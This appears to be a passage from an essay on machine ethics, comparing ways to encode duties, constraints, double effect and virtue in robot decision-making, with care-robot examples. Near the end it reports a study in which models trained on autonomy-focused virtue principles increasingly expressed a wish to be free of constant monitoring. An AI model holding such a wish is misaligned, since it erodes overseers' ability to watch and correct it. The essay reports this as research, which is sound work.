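Philosophers call rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes *consequentializing*. James Dreier described the method in 1993, and Douglas Portmore later defended a version of it. The method counts whatever is morally relevant about an act, according to the theory, as part of the act's outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad result. If the ban is absolute, every outcome in which the agent breaks a promise ranks below every outcome in which the agent keeps them all. Proponents claim that every moral theory has a ranking on which the acts it permits are exactly those with the best available outcomes.

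Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories have no such ranking. If they all had one, "right acts maximise the good" would mean no more than "right acts are right". Brown defines consequentialism generously, as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds and that an act is right if it leads to the best world available. For choices between finitely many options, this is equivalent to three conditions:

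- **Agent neutrality:** if two agents face the same possible outcomes, the same ones are right for both.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

A duty can easily fail the first condition. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished a goal of minimising violations of rights from a *side constraint* against committing one. Suppose that two carers will each deceive a resident unless a robot deceives one resident now. A robot with the goal of minimising deceptions will lie. A side constraint forbids the lie because it requires the robot, like each carer, to avoid deceiving anyone itself.

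Consequentializers can respond by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly an infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies. Brown replies that this leaves no single good for everyone to maximise. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, questions whether deontology always needs separate rankings, arguing that some versions are agent-neutral.

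An engineer can ignore most of this dispute, since a reward function already belongs to one robot. But giving each robot its own ranking isn't enough to express a side constraint against lying. If the robot loses the same amount for each of its own lies, it will tell one now to avoid telling two later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it will do so even if the two lies are six steps away, because their discounted penalty is 2 × 0.9⁶, or about 1.06 times the penalty for lying now. A side constraint would forbid the present lie even then. To match it, the ranking would have to change over time so that only the present lie counted, but a standard Markov decision process (MDP) adds up penalties from every step.

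If absolute duties can conflict, every available act may be wrong, which violates Brown's second condition. The third condition rules out theories that accept an outcome for being good enough. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the options with 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking of those two options gives the correct result in both cases.

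### Four ways to write a duty

Brown judges each act by what it would in fact lead to, whether or not the agent can know this. A robot usually has only probabilities, so the way its designer writes a duty matters more. The medication case can include two duties. The first is not to disclose the resident's refusal to anyone. Notifying a nurse certainly breaks this duty, and the other acts don't. The second is not to let her come to serious harm. The chance of breaking that duty is 0.05 if the robot accepts her refusal, 0.02 if it reminds her and 0.005 if it notifies a nurse.

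| How the designer writes the duty | Duty not to disclose | Duty to prevent serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | Reminds, but notifies if the harm is bad enough | Reminds, if the penalty is 100 |
| Infinite penalty | Reminds | Cannot rank the three acts |
| Lexicographic order | Reminds | Notifies |
| Hard constraint | Reminds | Notifies, if the cap is 0.01 |

A decision model can represent a duty of secrecy by adding a finite penalty, k, for disclosure. If serious harm has a value of −h, a robot without this penalty notifies a nurse once h exceeds 200. The penalty raises that threshold to 200 + k/0.015, because notifying lowers the chance of harm by 0.015 compared with reminding. With k = 12, the threshold is h = 1,000. A designer can raise k, but a bad enough harm will always outweigh it. A large finite penalty may satisfy deontologists who think that a duty gives way to prevent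 a disaster, but it won't satisfy those who believe in absolute duties.

An infinite penalty has no such turning point, and it works well when each act is certain either to break the duty or not to. It fails when there is only a risk, because minus infinity multiplied by 0.05 or by 0.005 is still minus infinity. Accepting the refusal and notifying a nurse are then equally bad, and pushing the resident down the stairs would be no worse. The ban on disclosure has the same problem in a real building, where a neighbour might overhear a reminder. Even if the chance of that is one in a million, reminding the resident has a value of minus infinity, and the robot will silently accept every refusal.

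One remedy is to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Barrington (2022) calls this "discounting" in *Deontological decision theory*. The robot could then treat it as impossible that someone will overhear the reminder. But the designer has to choose a cut-off, and no sensible cut-off would let the robot ignore a 0.005 chance of serious harm.

A *lexicographic order* ranks acts first by their chance of breaking the duty and uses the ordinary utilities only to settle ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. This at least distinguishes 0.05 from 0.005, but it has the same drawback as ranking any death above any number of injuries. The robot would call a nurse every night to reduce the chance of harm from 0.0051 to 0.005, however much the resident hated it.

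Under a *hard constraint*, the robot rules out every act that exceeds a limit and chooses the best of the rest by their ordinary utilities. A cap of 0.01 on the chance of serious harm leaves only notifying. A ban on disclosure leaves accepting and reminding, so the robot reminds her. If the designer imposes both constraints, no act is left, which is the kind of moral dilemma that Brown's second condition excludes. This result is useful to a designer testing the robot in a laboratory, because it exposes a conflict that a maximising program would have resolved without reporting it, but it doesn't help a robot already at the resident's bedside decide what to do.

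### Duties under risk

The cap of 0.01 also needs justification. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is trying to kill them or is unaware of them. Shooting him may be legitimate defence if he is trying to kill them, but if he is unaware of them, it is the intentional killing of an innocent person, which an absolutist theory forbids.

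Like Asimov's First Law, the duty forbids too much if it rules out every action that might breach it, and too little if it rules out only actions that are certain to. The natural compromise is to forbid actions whose probability of a breach exceeds a threshold, such as the cap in the medication case. Jackson and Smith object that several risks, each below the threshold, can add up to a risk above it.

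Suppose three residents refuse their medicine one evening, and the robot calls a nurse for each. Each call carries a 0.005 chance of serious harm, which is within the cap. The chance that at least one resident comes to harm is 1 − 0.995³, or about 0.015, which exceeds it. The robot may therefore make each call but not all three, even though it has no safer alternative. A company whose robots make 200 such calls has a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious harm. It seems absurd that the company should do wrong by making calls that are each permissible.

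Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by arguing that if the duty rests on what an individual is entitled to object to, we should not add up risks to different people. Each of the three residents faces a risk of 0.005, and none faces the combined 0.015, so nobody is entitled to object to the three calls together.

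The reply is convincing for three residents, and it implies that the robot should keep a running total of risk for each person instead of one for the whole home. If the same resident refuses on three nights, her own risk is about 0.015, and she could object to that. But the designer must then choose the period over which to add up her risks. If she refused every night for a year, the total would be about 0.84 even if the robot called a nurse each time, and the robot could do nothing to keep it below the cap. Reasoning from individual objections therefore supports a separate limit for each person but doesn't determine its level or the period it covers.

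Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from a principle of rational choice. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. It is hard to see any reason to choose the dominated option.

In Tarsney's example, you have a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise has a value of plus infinity and breaking one has a value of minus infinity. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Let p be the probability that you promised. For any value above 5 and up to 20, painting has probability p of being worth at least that much, and the game has probability 1 − p. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any other value, so it dominates exactly when p is at least 0.5.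 This method avoids multiplying infinities by probabilities or choosing the threshold by intuition.

The result depends on giving a kept promise infinite value. If keeping it were merely innocent and worth 5, painting would never be worth 20, so it would not dominate the game at any probability below 1. A threshold of 0.5 would also be useless for the care robot, because its riskiest act has a 0.05 chance of serious harm. Tarsney's argument suits choices between clearly keeping a duty and possibly breaking it, but the robot has to choose between different small risks.

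Other deontologists use finite numbers. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, points out that a "utility" need only measure how strongly our reasons support an outcome, and that an outcome includes the act that led to it. The number can therefore reflect that the robot broke a promise, or that it harmed someone rather than failing to help. Lazar rejects the common argument that maximising expected utility gives good results in the long run, because a deontologist does not think such results justify breaking a duty today. He also wants to permit some acts that are not the best, such as keeping your last theatre ticket when someone else would enjoy the play slightly more. A robot's designer will care less about this permission than about Lazar's duties, because a robot has no leisure of its own to give up.

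Lazar warns that without a deontological decision theory, future artificial agents will all be consequentialists. His approach is also the easiest for engineers to adopt, since their software already uses finite utilities. Tarsney objects that it gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. That seems right about absolute duties, because the approach gives breaking them a very large but finite penalty, which other considerations can outweigh. The objection is weaker for deontologists like Ross, who always held that duties can outweigh one another.

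### Constraints on a whole policy

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), keep duties out of the reward altogether. The robot's task has an ordinary MDP. A separate *moral principle*, ρ, classifies each policy π as moral or immoral, and the robot looks for the most valuable policy among the moral ones:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

The principle applies to the policy as a whole, whereas an ethical governor checks one action at a time and could approve a series of small risks without accounting for their total.

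To find that policy, Svegliato and colleagues turn the problem into a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation in which every formula is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The unknowns are μ(s, a), the discounted number of times that the robot can expect to take action *a* in state *s*. The value of a policy is then the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. The visits must also be consistent with how the world works. For every state s′,

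Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a)

where d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. In words, the robot can only be in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Once the program has found the best values of μ, the share of each action in a state's total gives the probability with which the robot should take it.

Moral principles become further constraints on μ. One, which the paper presents as a simple version of divine command theory, rules out any action that might lead to a state listed as forbidden. A second, for prima facie duties, assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and requires that the expected total penalty not exceed a tolerance τ. A third allows only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same state.

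In the medication case, notifying a nurse is the only single act that keeps the chance of harm within the cap of 0.01, and its expected utility is −4.5. The linear program can do better by mixing acts. If the robot reminds the resident with probability 1/3 and notifies a nurse with probability 2/3, the chance of harm is 0.02/3 + 0.01/3 = 0.01, and the expected utility is −1 − 3 = −4.

Before the robot draws its random number, the resident's risk is within the limit. But on nights when the draw selects a reminder, her risk is 0.02, and she could reasonably ask why the robot didn't call the nurse. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies from their planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. A designer who agrees can require the robot to always take the same act in a given state, but the problem is then no longer a linear program and may take much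 longer to solve.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car that had to cross a city quickly. They measured the *price of morality*, the value the car loses by following the principle, as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy. On three routes, this loss was 15–20 per cent when the car was forbidden to exceed the speed limit, and 21–28 per cent when it was also forbidden to drive at normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic. With prima facie duties, the loss fell as the tolerance rose, from 16–24 per cent at a tolerance of 3 to 7–19 per cent at 9. The program therefore responds sensibly to its settings, but these results don't establish which setting is right.

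In a second test, seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car obey a rule that let it drive too fast for the traffic at most once per trip on average, and never at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert tried to do this by changing the reward and, separately, by setting duties, penalties and a tolerance. All the policies made with duties met the rule and were as fast as it allowed, while most of those made by changing the reward were either too slow or broke the rule. The experts needed 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards.

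Seven people is a small sample, and the rule, which limits average violations, closely resembles the form of input the new method takes. Mathematics may also explain some of the difference. An MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, so no reward can make a random mixture better than every policy that doesn't. In the medication case, adding less than 100 to the penalty for serious harm makes the robot always remind, and adding more makes it always notify. At exactly 100 the two acts tie, and nothing in the reward makes the robot choose them in a ratio of one to two. An expert who could adjust only the reward could have had the same difficulty averaging exactly one violation.

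If no policy satisfies the principle, the system is *unrealizable*, as when the robot has both the cap and the ban on disclosure. Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications and perhaps change the model or the principle. The fault is often in the model. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes a power plant whose software can set only a high or a low price, so customers pay too much whenever a normal price would be best. The care robot may similarly lack an option. If it could ask the resident for permission to tell a nurse, and she agreed, notifying the nurse would no longer break the duty. If she refused permission too, the conflict would be real, and someone would have to decide which duty takes priority. When every policy is open to objection, Kolker and colleagues' planner chooses the least objectionable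 one, so it does not return an empty list.

### What a reward cannot express

Some duties cannot be expressed by a reward even if the robot never randomises. In 2021 the computer scientist David Abel and colleagues studied which tasks can be expressed by a *Markov reward*, a reward that depends only on the present step. They described tasks in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also found tractable methods that construct a suitable reward for a given task or determine that none exists.

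Equal treatment is an example. Suppose the robot visits Ann and then Ben, who have both refused the same vitamin. It may notify a nurse about both or about neither, but reporting only one of them would be unfair. The reward must therefore rank both fair policies above both unfair ones. For "notify about both" to beat "notify about Ann only", notifying must earn more than accepting the refusal when the robot is with Ben. But for "notify about neither" to beat "notify about Ben only", accepting his refusal must earn more than notifying, so no reward can meet both requirements.

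A ranking of complete worlds can express this duty by putting the two fair worlds at the top. A consequentializer may therefore be able to express a theory as a ranking even when a robot's reward can't express it. The usual solution is to add what the robot did for Ann to the state description, so that the reward when it deals with Ben can depend on it. This works, but every remembered fact makes the model larger, and twenty yes-or-no facts multiply the number of states by about a million. A moral principle that judges whole policies can state the requirement without the extra memory, though the resulting problem may be harder to solve.

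### Learned reasons and shields

So far, the designer has written every duty in advance. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that learns its duties from corrections. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. Dargasz adds a separate unit that stores reasons and derives obligations from them.

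In her example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be on the bridge, where the robot could knock them off, or in the water, where they will drown unless it rescues them. The unit contains *default rules*, which hold unless a stronger rule defeats them, in a form that the philosopher John Horty developed. One rule obliges the robot not to push anyone off the bridge, and another obliges it to rescue anyone in the water. A priority order determines which obligation takes precedence if the robot can't meet both.

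At first the robot may lack the rule about rescue and drive past a drowning person. A *moral judge*, such as a group of people affected by the system, then tells the robot that it had a reason to stop. The robot adds the rule and applies it whenever the same fact recurs. The judge can teach it priorities in the same way.

Prohibitions and positive duties need different mechanisms. For a prohibition, Dargasz proposes *shielding*, in which a component removes any action that would break the rule before the agent chooses. Removing actions will not rescue a drowning person, so the robot learns rescue as a separate task and puts the delivery aside when the obligation arises. In the medication case, a shield could stop the robot from hiding a pill in food, while calling a nurse about refused insulin would be a separate task.

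Dargasz reports that a first version learned the reasons and acted on them in simulated bridge worlds. The moral judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the agent recovered rules that someone had already written down. People would give less consistent corrections. Dargasz also discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A rule triggered by "someone is in the water" applies even when the person is almost certainly out of reach, so the robot might abandon an urgent delivery of blood to attempt the rescue.

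### Double effect

Dargasz suggests that if the robot learns to put rescue first, it could arguably be justified in pushing one person off the bridge to save another. Many deontologists would first ask how the push contributes to the rescue. Suppose two people are drowning and a third is standing on the bridge. In one plan, the robot knocks the bystander into the water as it speeds across to reach the swimmers. In another, it pushes the bystander in so that the swimmers can hold on to him until it arrives. Under both plans, the swimmers live and the bystander drowns.

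The *doctrine of double effect*, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, distinguishes the plans. In a common version, an act with a harmful effect is permissible only if:

- the act is not forbidden in itself;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the harm;
- the harm is not a means to the good effect;
- the good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

Speeding across may pass this test, but using the bystander as a float does not, because that plan requires him to be in the water. If he had jumped aside, speeding across would still have succeeded, while the plan to use him as a float would have failed.

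An MDP that records only the acts, the final outcomes and their probabilities gives both plans the same value. A more detailed model could include the moment when the swimmers grab the bystander, but the robot's total reward still wouldn't depend on whether the harm brought about the good result. The designer could give the second plan a lower reward by hand, but only after working out that it uses the bystander as a means, which is the judgment the robot was supposed to make.

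Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord formalised the doctrine of double effect in 2017. Their logic can express what an agent believes, intends and ought to do, and when events happen and what they cause. A theorem prover checks whether a proposed act meets each of the doctrine's conditions. They tested the system on versions of the trolley problem, where it permitted diverting a runaway trolley onto a track with one person but not using someone's body to stop the trolley.

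The HERA project (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), whose developers include Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen, uses causal models instead. The designer lists the possible acts and consequences, writes an equation for what causes each consequence, and specifies each consequence's utility and whether the agent intends it. To test whether a harm is a means, the program can remove the harm, keep the other equations unchanged, and check whether the good effect still occurs. Under the second plan, the swimmers drown if the bystander stays dry, so his fall is a means to saving them. Kolker and colleagues note that Lindner's methods for evaluating plans assume that the effects of actions are certain. A real robot would also need the probability of each effect.

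The condition about intention is the hardest to justify. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argued that intentions don't normally determine whether an act is permissible. If a doctor gives a dying patient the right dose of morphine but hopes it will kill the patient, the doctor has a bad motive, but the patient should still get the morphine. A robot designer who accepts this argument could keep the test for means and drop the one for intentions.

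The test for means still needs a causal model of the robot's plan. Suppose a care robot has learned by trial and error that residents take their pills more often when it mentions their refusal in front of visitors. The remark may work because the visitors encourage the resident, or because it shames her into giving in. The robot's policy doesn't record which, and the reward is the same either way. To apply the doctrine, someone would have to find out whether the remark still works when she isn't embarrassed.

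## Virtue, care and case-by-case judgment

An experienced nurse can often tell whether a resident who refuses a pill is tired, frightened or sure of her decision, and acts differently in each case. The nurse may be unable to name a rule she followed. Virtue ethicists, care ethicists and particularists think this is normal. They deny that we can derive the right act from a list of duties or a sum of values, even if the list is complete or the sum accurate. They differ over what matters most: the character of the person acting, the relationships between the people involved, or the details of the case.

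### Practical wisdom, care and particularism

Aristotle thought of a virtue as a settled disposition to act and feel well, usually between two faults. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness. As *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) emphasises, Aristotle judged both the act and the disposition behind it, including the person's feelings and reasons. If two carers speak gently to a resident, one because he is fond of her and the other because the manager is watching, only the first shows the virtue of kindness.

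Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is the ability to recognise what a situation calls for and what would be good for the people in it. Aristotle thought young people could not have it, because it takes long experience of particular cases. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse built a criterion of right action on this idea: an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. The criterion yields rules such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is cruel". But these rules are of little use to a programmer, because someone still has to judge whether honesty requires telling a care-home resident with dementia, yet again, that her husband is dead.

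The *ethics of care* began with the American psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). Her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg had measured moral development by how far people reasoned from abstract principles of justice. He asked, for example, whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. An eleven-year-old boy, Jake, said yes, because a life is worth more than property. Amy, also eleven, thought Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die, and suggested that he borrow the money or talk it over with the druggist. Her answer scored as less mature on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argued that Amy was thinking about a different problem: how people who depend on one another can work out a solution.

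The political scientist Joan Tronto divided care into four phases, each with its own value, which *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* summarises. In the medication case they might look like this:

- **Caring about** (attentiveness): someone notices that the resident has refused her dose and seems unhappy.
- **Caring for** (responsibility): someone takes on the job of finding out why.
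- **Care-giving** (competence): someone who knows the medicine and the resident deals with the problem.
- **Care-receiving** (responsiveness): the carer finds out how she reacts, and changes course if the care isn't helping.

A common objection is that care ethics favours people who already have someone close to them. *Bounded Morality* (2026) formalises care ethics in a way that makes this easy to see. The agent considers only people within a certain distance of a central person in a network of relationships, and adds up the value of each relationship over time. A resident whom nobody visits has few relationships and so contributes little to the total. A care ethicist would probably reject the formula because it is another sum, but would still need some way to protect that resident. Tronto's answer was to combine care with a theory of justice.

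Particularism goes furthest in rejecting rules. Its best-known defender, the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, holds that a feature that is a reason for an action in one case can be a reason against it in another. Suppose a care worker is about to tell a joke at bingo. The fact that the residents will laugh is normally a reason to tell it, but if the joke is about one resident's incontinence, the laughter makes telling it worse.

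This is more radical than Ross's view, on which even an outweighed duty always counts on the same side. The Andersons build the same assumption into their systems, whose scores never count preventing harm against an action. A defender of principles can reply that the joke only shows we described the feature badly, and that *harmless* amusement always counts in favour. Particularists answer that we need judgment to tell which amusement is harmless, and that further exceptions will turn up.

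### Guarini's network

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested whether a machine could judge moral cases without being given any principles. He trained a small neural network on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting another die. The descriptions included motives and consequences, such as self-defence, revenge or saving many lives. Each training case came with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, and training adjusted the strengths of the network's connections until its answers matched. The network then gave the expected verdict on most of the cases it had not seen.

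The result suggests that a machine can sort simple moral cases without consulting explicit principles. But the person who labelled the cases may have been following a principle, in which case the network may have learned it from the labels.

A network can also learn the kind of reversal that Dancy describes. Suppose it scores whether a robot should remind a resident about her pill. Let V be 1 if a visitor is in the room, and let H be 1 if she has asked her visitors to help her remember. If she hasn't asked, a visitor's presence is a reason to wait, because the reminder would embarrass her. If she has, it's a reason to speak. No fixed weight on V can produce both effects, but a network with an extra unit that responds only when V and H are both 1 can calculate

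score = −V + 2 × V × H

A visitor then changes the score by −1 if she hasn't asked for help and by +1 if she has. A particularist could point out that the same feature counts against a reminder in one case and for it in the other. But a defender of principles could read the formula as a rule not to remind her in front of visitors unless she has asked them to help. In a network with thousands of connections, the corresponding rule might be too long for anyone to state, though the network would still apply one fixed function to every case. Particularists can reply that a function nobody could state or teach is not a moral principle. The network's success is compatible with both views.

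Guarini thought it might be possible to classify some cases without principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases, as a nurse does when she changes her mind about hiding pills in food. His network could not detect conflicts between its own verdicts.

### Artificial virtuous agents

Tolmeijer and colleagues found no machine in their survey that relied on virtue ethics alone. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, presented what he believed was the first. In his general design, an agent goes through five steps:

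1. An input network classifies the situation and passes it to the relevant virtue.
2. The virtue, which is also a network, selects an action.
3. An outcome network classifies what happened as a result.
4. A reward system checks whether the outcome served the agent's goal. Stenseke calls the goal its *eudaimonic type*, after Aristotle's word for flourishing.
5. A learning system strengthens the virtue if it did and weakens it if it didn't.

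The experiment represented each virtue as a single number between −1 and 1. Courage ran from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceitfulness to truthfulness.

A hundred simulated agents lived on an island surrounded by four others. Every day each agent crossed a bridge to look for food, which grew on only one of the outer islands at a time. Each crossing carried a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water. Agents could ask where the food was, call for help or beg, and the others responded according to their virtues. An agent with honesty above 0 told the truth if it knew the answer, and one with generosity above 0 shared its food. An agent attempted a rescue if its courage was greater than the strength of the current, a random number between −1 and 1. If the rescue failed, both agents drowned.

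This is a *tragedy of the commons*, where people who each act in their own interest leave everyone worse off. Helping brings an agent no immediate benefit, but all agents are more likely to die if nobody helps.

The rules also determine how much courage is best for the group. If the current has strength s, a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2. If an agent ignores a call and nobody else responds, one life is lost. If a rescue fails, two agents die, so an attempt loses 1 + s lives on average. Attempting a rescue therefore saves lives on average only if s is below 0. An agent with courage of exactly 0 attempts those rescues and no others, so in Stenseke's world Aristotle's midpoint between cowardice and recklessness is also the setting a utilitarian would recommend, because it minimises expected drownings.

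Stenseke compared agents with three different goals. Selfish agents gained when they refused to help, a second type sought praise and avoided blame from their neighbours, and a third combined selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also learn from moral exemplars. An agent met another at random and copied its virtues if they shared a goal and the other had been more successful at it. New agents replaced the dead and usually inherited the average of two other agents' virtues, so characters could also change by a kind of evolution.

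| Agents' goal | Death rate without exemplars | Death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The figures are averages over ten runs of 1,000 days each. The mixed goal with exemplars had the lowest death rate, about 26 per cent below that of agents that learned nothing. Praise and blame lowered the rate by only about 10 per cent, which is less than the usual variation between runs without learning. Agents praised every rescue and every gift, even unwise ones, and so taught one another to be reckless.

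In Stenseke's experiment, copying exemplars raised the death rate of selfish agents by a third, because they copied the agents most successful at being selfish. Learning from role models helps only if the standard for choosing them is good, and Stenseke supplied that standard.

He acknowledges that judging the agents by their death rate leaves out values such as equality and justice. Each situation also involved only one virtue, so the agents never had to choose between honesty and kindness, as a carer often must. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, call experiments like this a good starting point but say more work is needed on large, real-world problems.

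### Is it virtue or reward learning?

Stenseke describes his agent as a Markov decision process in which the reward is written Φ, for eudaimonic reward, instead of the usual R. The agent learns to maximise Φ just as other reinforcement learners maximise R, so a sceptic could call this consequentialism described in the terms of virtue ethics.

He answers that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces the action. A brave person may have learned from past results, but she doesn't calculate when she sees a child fall into a river. *Bounded Morality* similarly describes virtue as a learned policy for acting without looking ahead. The agent is fast because all the computing happens during learning.

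Stenseke's agents act from a learned policy, whereas a robot like Winfield's simulates the consequences before each move. But having a learned policy doesn't distinguish virtue from reinforcement learning in general. A cleaning robot trained to avoid walls has one too, and we don't call it prudent. An Aristotelian would also require at least that the disposition last and that it respond to the right reasons.

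*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes a test of whether an agent's disposition is stable. Researchers would change the agent's incentives or its partners and measure whether its good behaviour persists. Stenseke's agents would probably fail if they were still learning. Their virtues change in steps of 0.1, so about ten punished rescues would reduce an agent's courage from 1 to 0. We would not expect an honest nurse to become a liar after she had suffered for her honesty ten times. But a robot whose learning has been switched off would pass easily, and so would one with a persistent vice. The test can show that a disposition is stable, which is only part of what makes it a virtue.

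Ghasemi and Crowley also discuss *affinity-based* reinforcement learning, which pulls an agent towards a model of virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises

J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is its expected reward, L is the average squared difference between its action probabilities and those of the virtuous model, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose a companion robot earns an extra reward g each time it flatters a resident instead of telling her the truth, while the model always tells the truth. The robot's best probability of telling the truth is then 1 − g/(2λ), as long as that isn't negative. With g = 1 and λ = 5 it is honest 90 per cent of the time. If the reward for flattery rises to 4, its honesty falls to 60 per cent. Honesty has a price here, just as a duty does when a designer writes it as a finite penalty.

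Ghasemi and Crowley recommend keeping a separate score for each virtue, which would make such trade-offs visible. Someone would then have to choose between a more honest policy and a kinder one. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether any of these methods can ultimately avoid reducing ethics to a single number, and suggest that if none can, the problem may be with standard reinforcement learning itself.

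*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) looks for virtue in language models by asking a model to rank five responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas. It compares the model's rankings with reference rankings for five virtues, including practical wisdom. At least 95 per cent of respondents had confirmed each reference ranking. This method measures which answers a model prefers, not how it is disposed to act. A fixed ranking is also an odd measure of practical wisdom, which is supposed to be most useful where people have no agreed answer.

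Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, fine-tuned language models on answers revised to fit one of three sets of principles. The first described an Aristotelian agent with autonomy and a sense of its own worth, the second described an agent subordinate to humans, and the third was a general list for a helpful and harmless assistant. The models trained on the Aristotelian principles were especially good at avoiding ordinary misuse, such as helping with weapons or harassment. With more training, however, they showed more of the traits that the researchers consider dangerous in a very powerful system, including a wish to be free of constant monitoring. The models trained to be subordinate showed the fewest of these traits but were the easiest to misuse.

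The title claims more than the experiment supports, because the virtuous agent's principles included autonomy and dignity. Another strand of virtue ethics, which Stenseke traces to Plato and Aristotle, ties virtues to a thing's function, so a self-driving truck and a companion robot need different virtues. By that standard, a good care robot would be patient and truthful but would not need to value its own independence. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test such a set of principles.

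### Designing a robot to lift a patient

Care ethicists have had more influence on how people design robots than on how robots make decisions. In *Designing Robots for Care*, van Wynsberghe (2012) argued that robots in the nurse-patient relationship need ethical scrutiny so that they don't interfere with the values of care. Her method, care-centred value-sensitive design, builds on Tronto's four values. *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a presentation from the Dutch engineering society KIVI, lists what a designer should examine: the setting, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot, and how moral values appear in the practice.

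An engineer might see lifting a patient out of bed as moving 70 kilograms safely from a mattress to a chair. The patient also wants not to be handled like cargo, and the nurse wants to protect her back. During the lift, the nurse may notice a bruise or hear that the patient slept badly. A designer could build a robot that lifts the patient without a nurse, or a powered suit that makes the nurse stronger.

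| Value | Robot lifts alone | Nurse lifts in a powered suit |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Sensors have to detect pain or fear | Nurse can see the patient's face |
| Responsibility | Staff may be unsure who answers for a fall | Nurse remains in charge of the lift |
| Competence | Strong, and may free the nurse for other work | Protects the nurse's back but takes her time |
| Responsiveness | Patient needs a reliable way to stop it | Patient can ask the nurse to slow down |

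The suit looks better for most patients in a nursing home. For someone who lives alone, or who hates being touched by strangers, a robot that lifts alone might be better. Its designers could partly make up for the nurse's absence by having it ask before touching the patient, stop when told to, and call someone if the patient cries out. In the University of Twente's *designing robots with care*, van Wynsberghe says that nobody can simply declare one robot suited to care and another not, because each case needs a fresh assessment.

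In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) tried the method at a robotics company that was developing software to steer a robot around people. He interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and found that the two groups understood the same care values differently. He then translated the values into technical constraints, and 20 patients, carers and managers evaluated the result. They judged identical movements differently in different care settings. The software still chose the robot's path by minimising a weighted objective function, and someone had to set the weights. But the engineers now had a procedure for recording such trade-offs as ethical decisions, which they might previously have left as unexamined defaults.

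### What caregivers think

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed a much larger group online: 298 people with experience in healthcare, 152 from the United States and 146 from Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched short videos of four kinds of robot, rated them on seven-point scales, and could write answers to open questions. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs, or helped patients walk using a wearable frame.

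Average ratings were mostly favourable. On ethical acceptability, the walking aid scored about 0.3 points higher than the bed robot and the monitoring robot. Londoño and colleagues conclude that caregivers prefer robots for logistical and physically demanding tasks. The bed robot doesn't fit that conclusion well, because it does heavy work and both groups rated it the least useful. The written answers suggest a better explanation. Participants liked that the walking aid increased patients' independence, and worried that the bed robot might drop someone.

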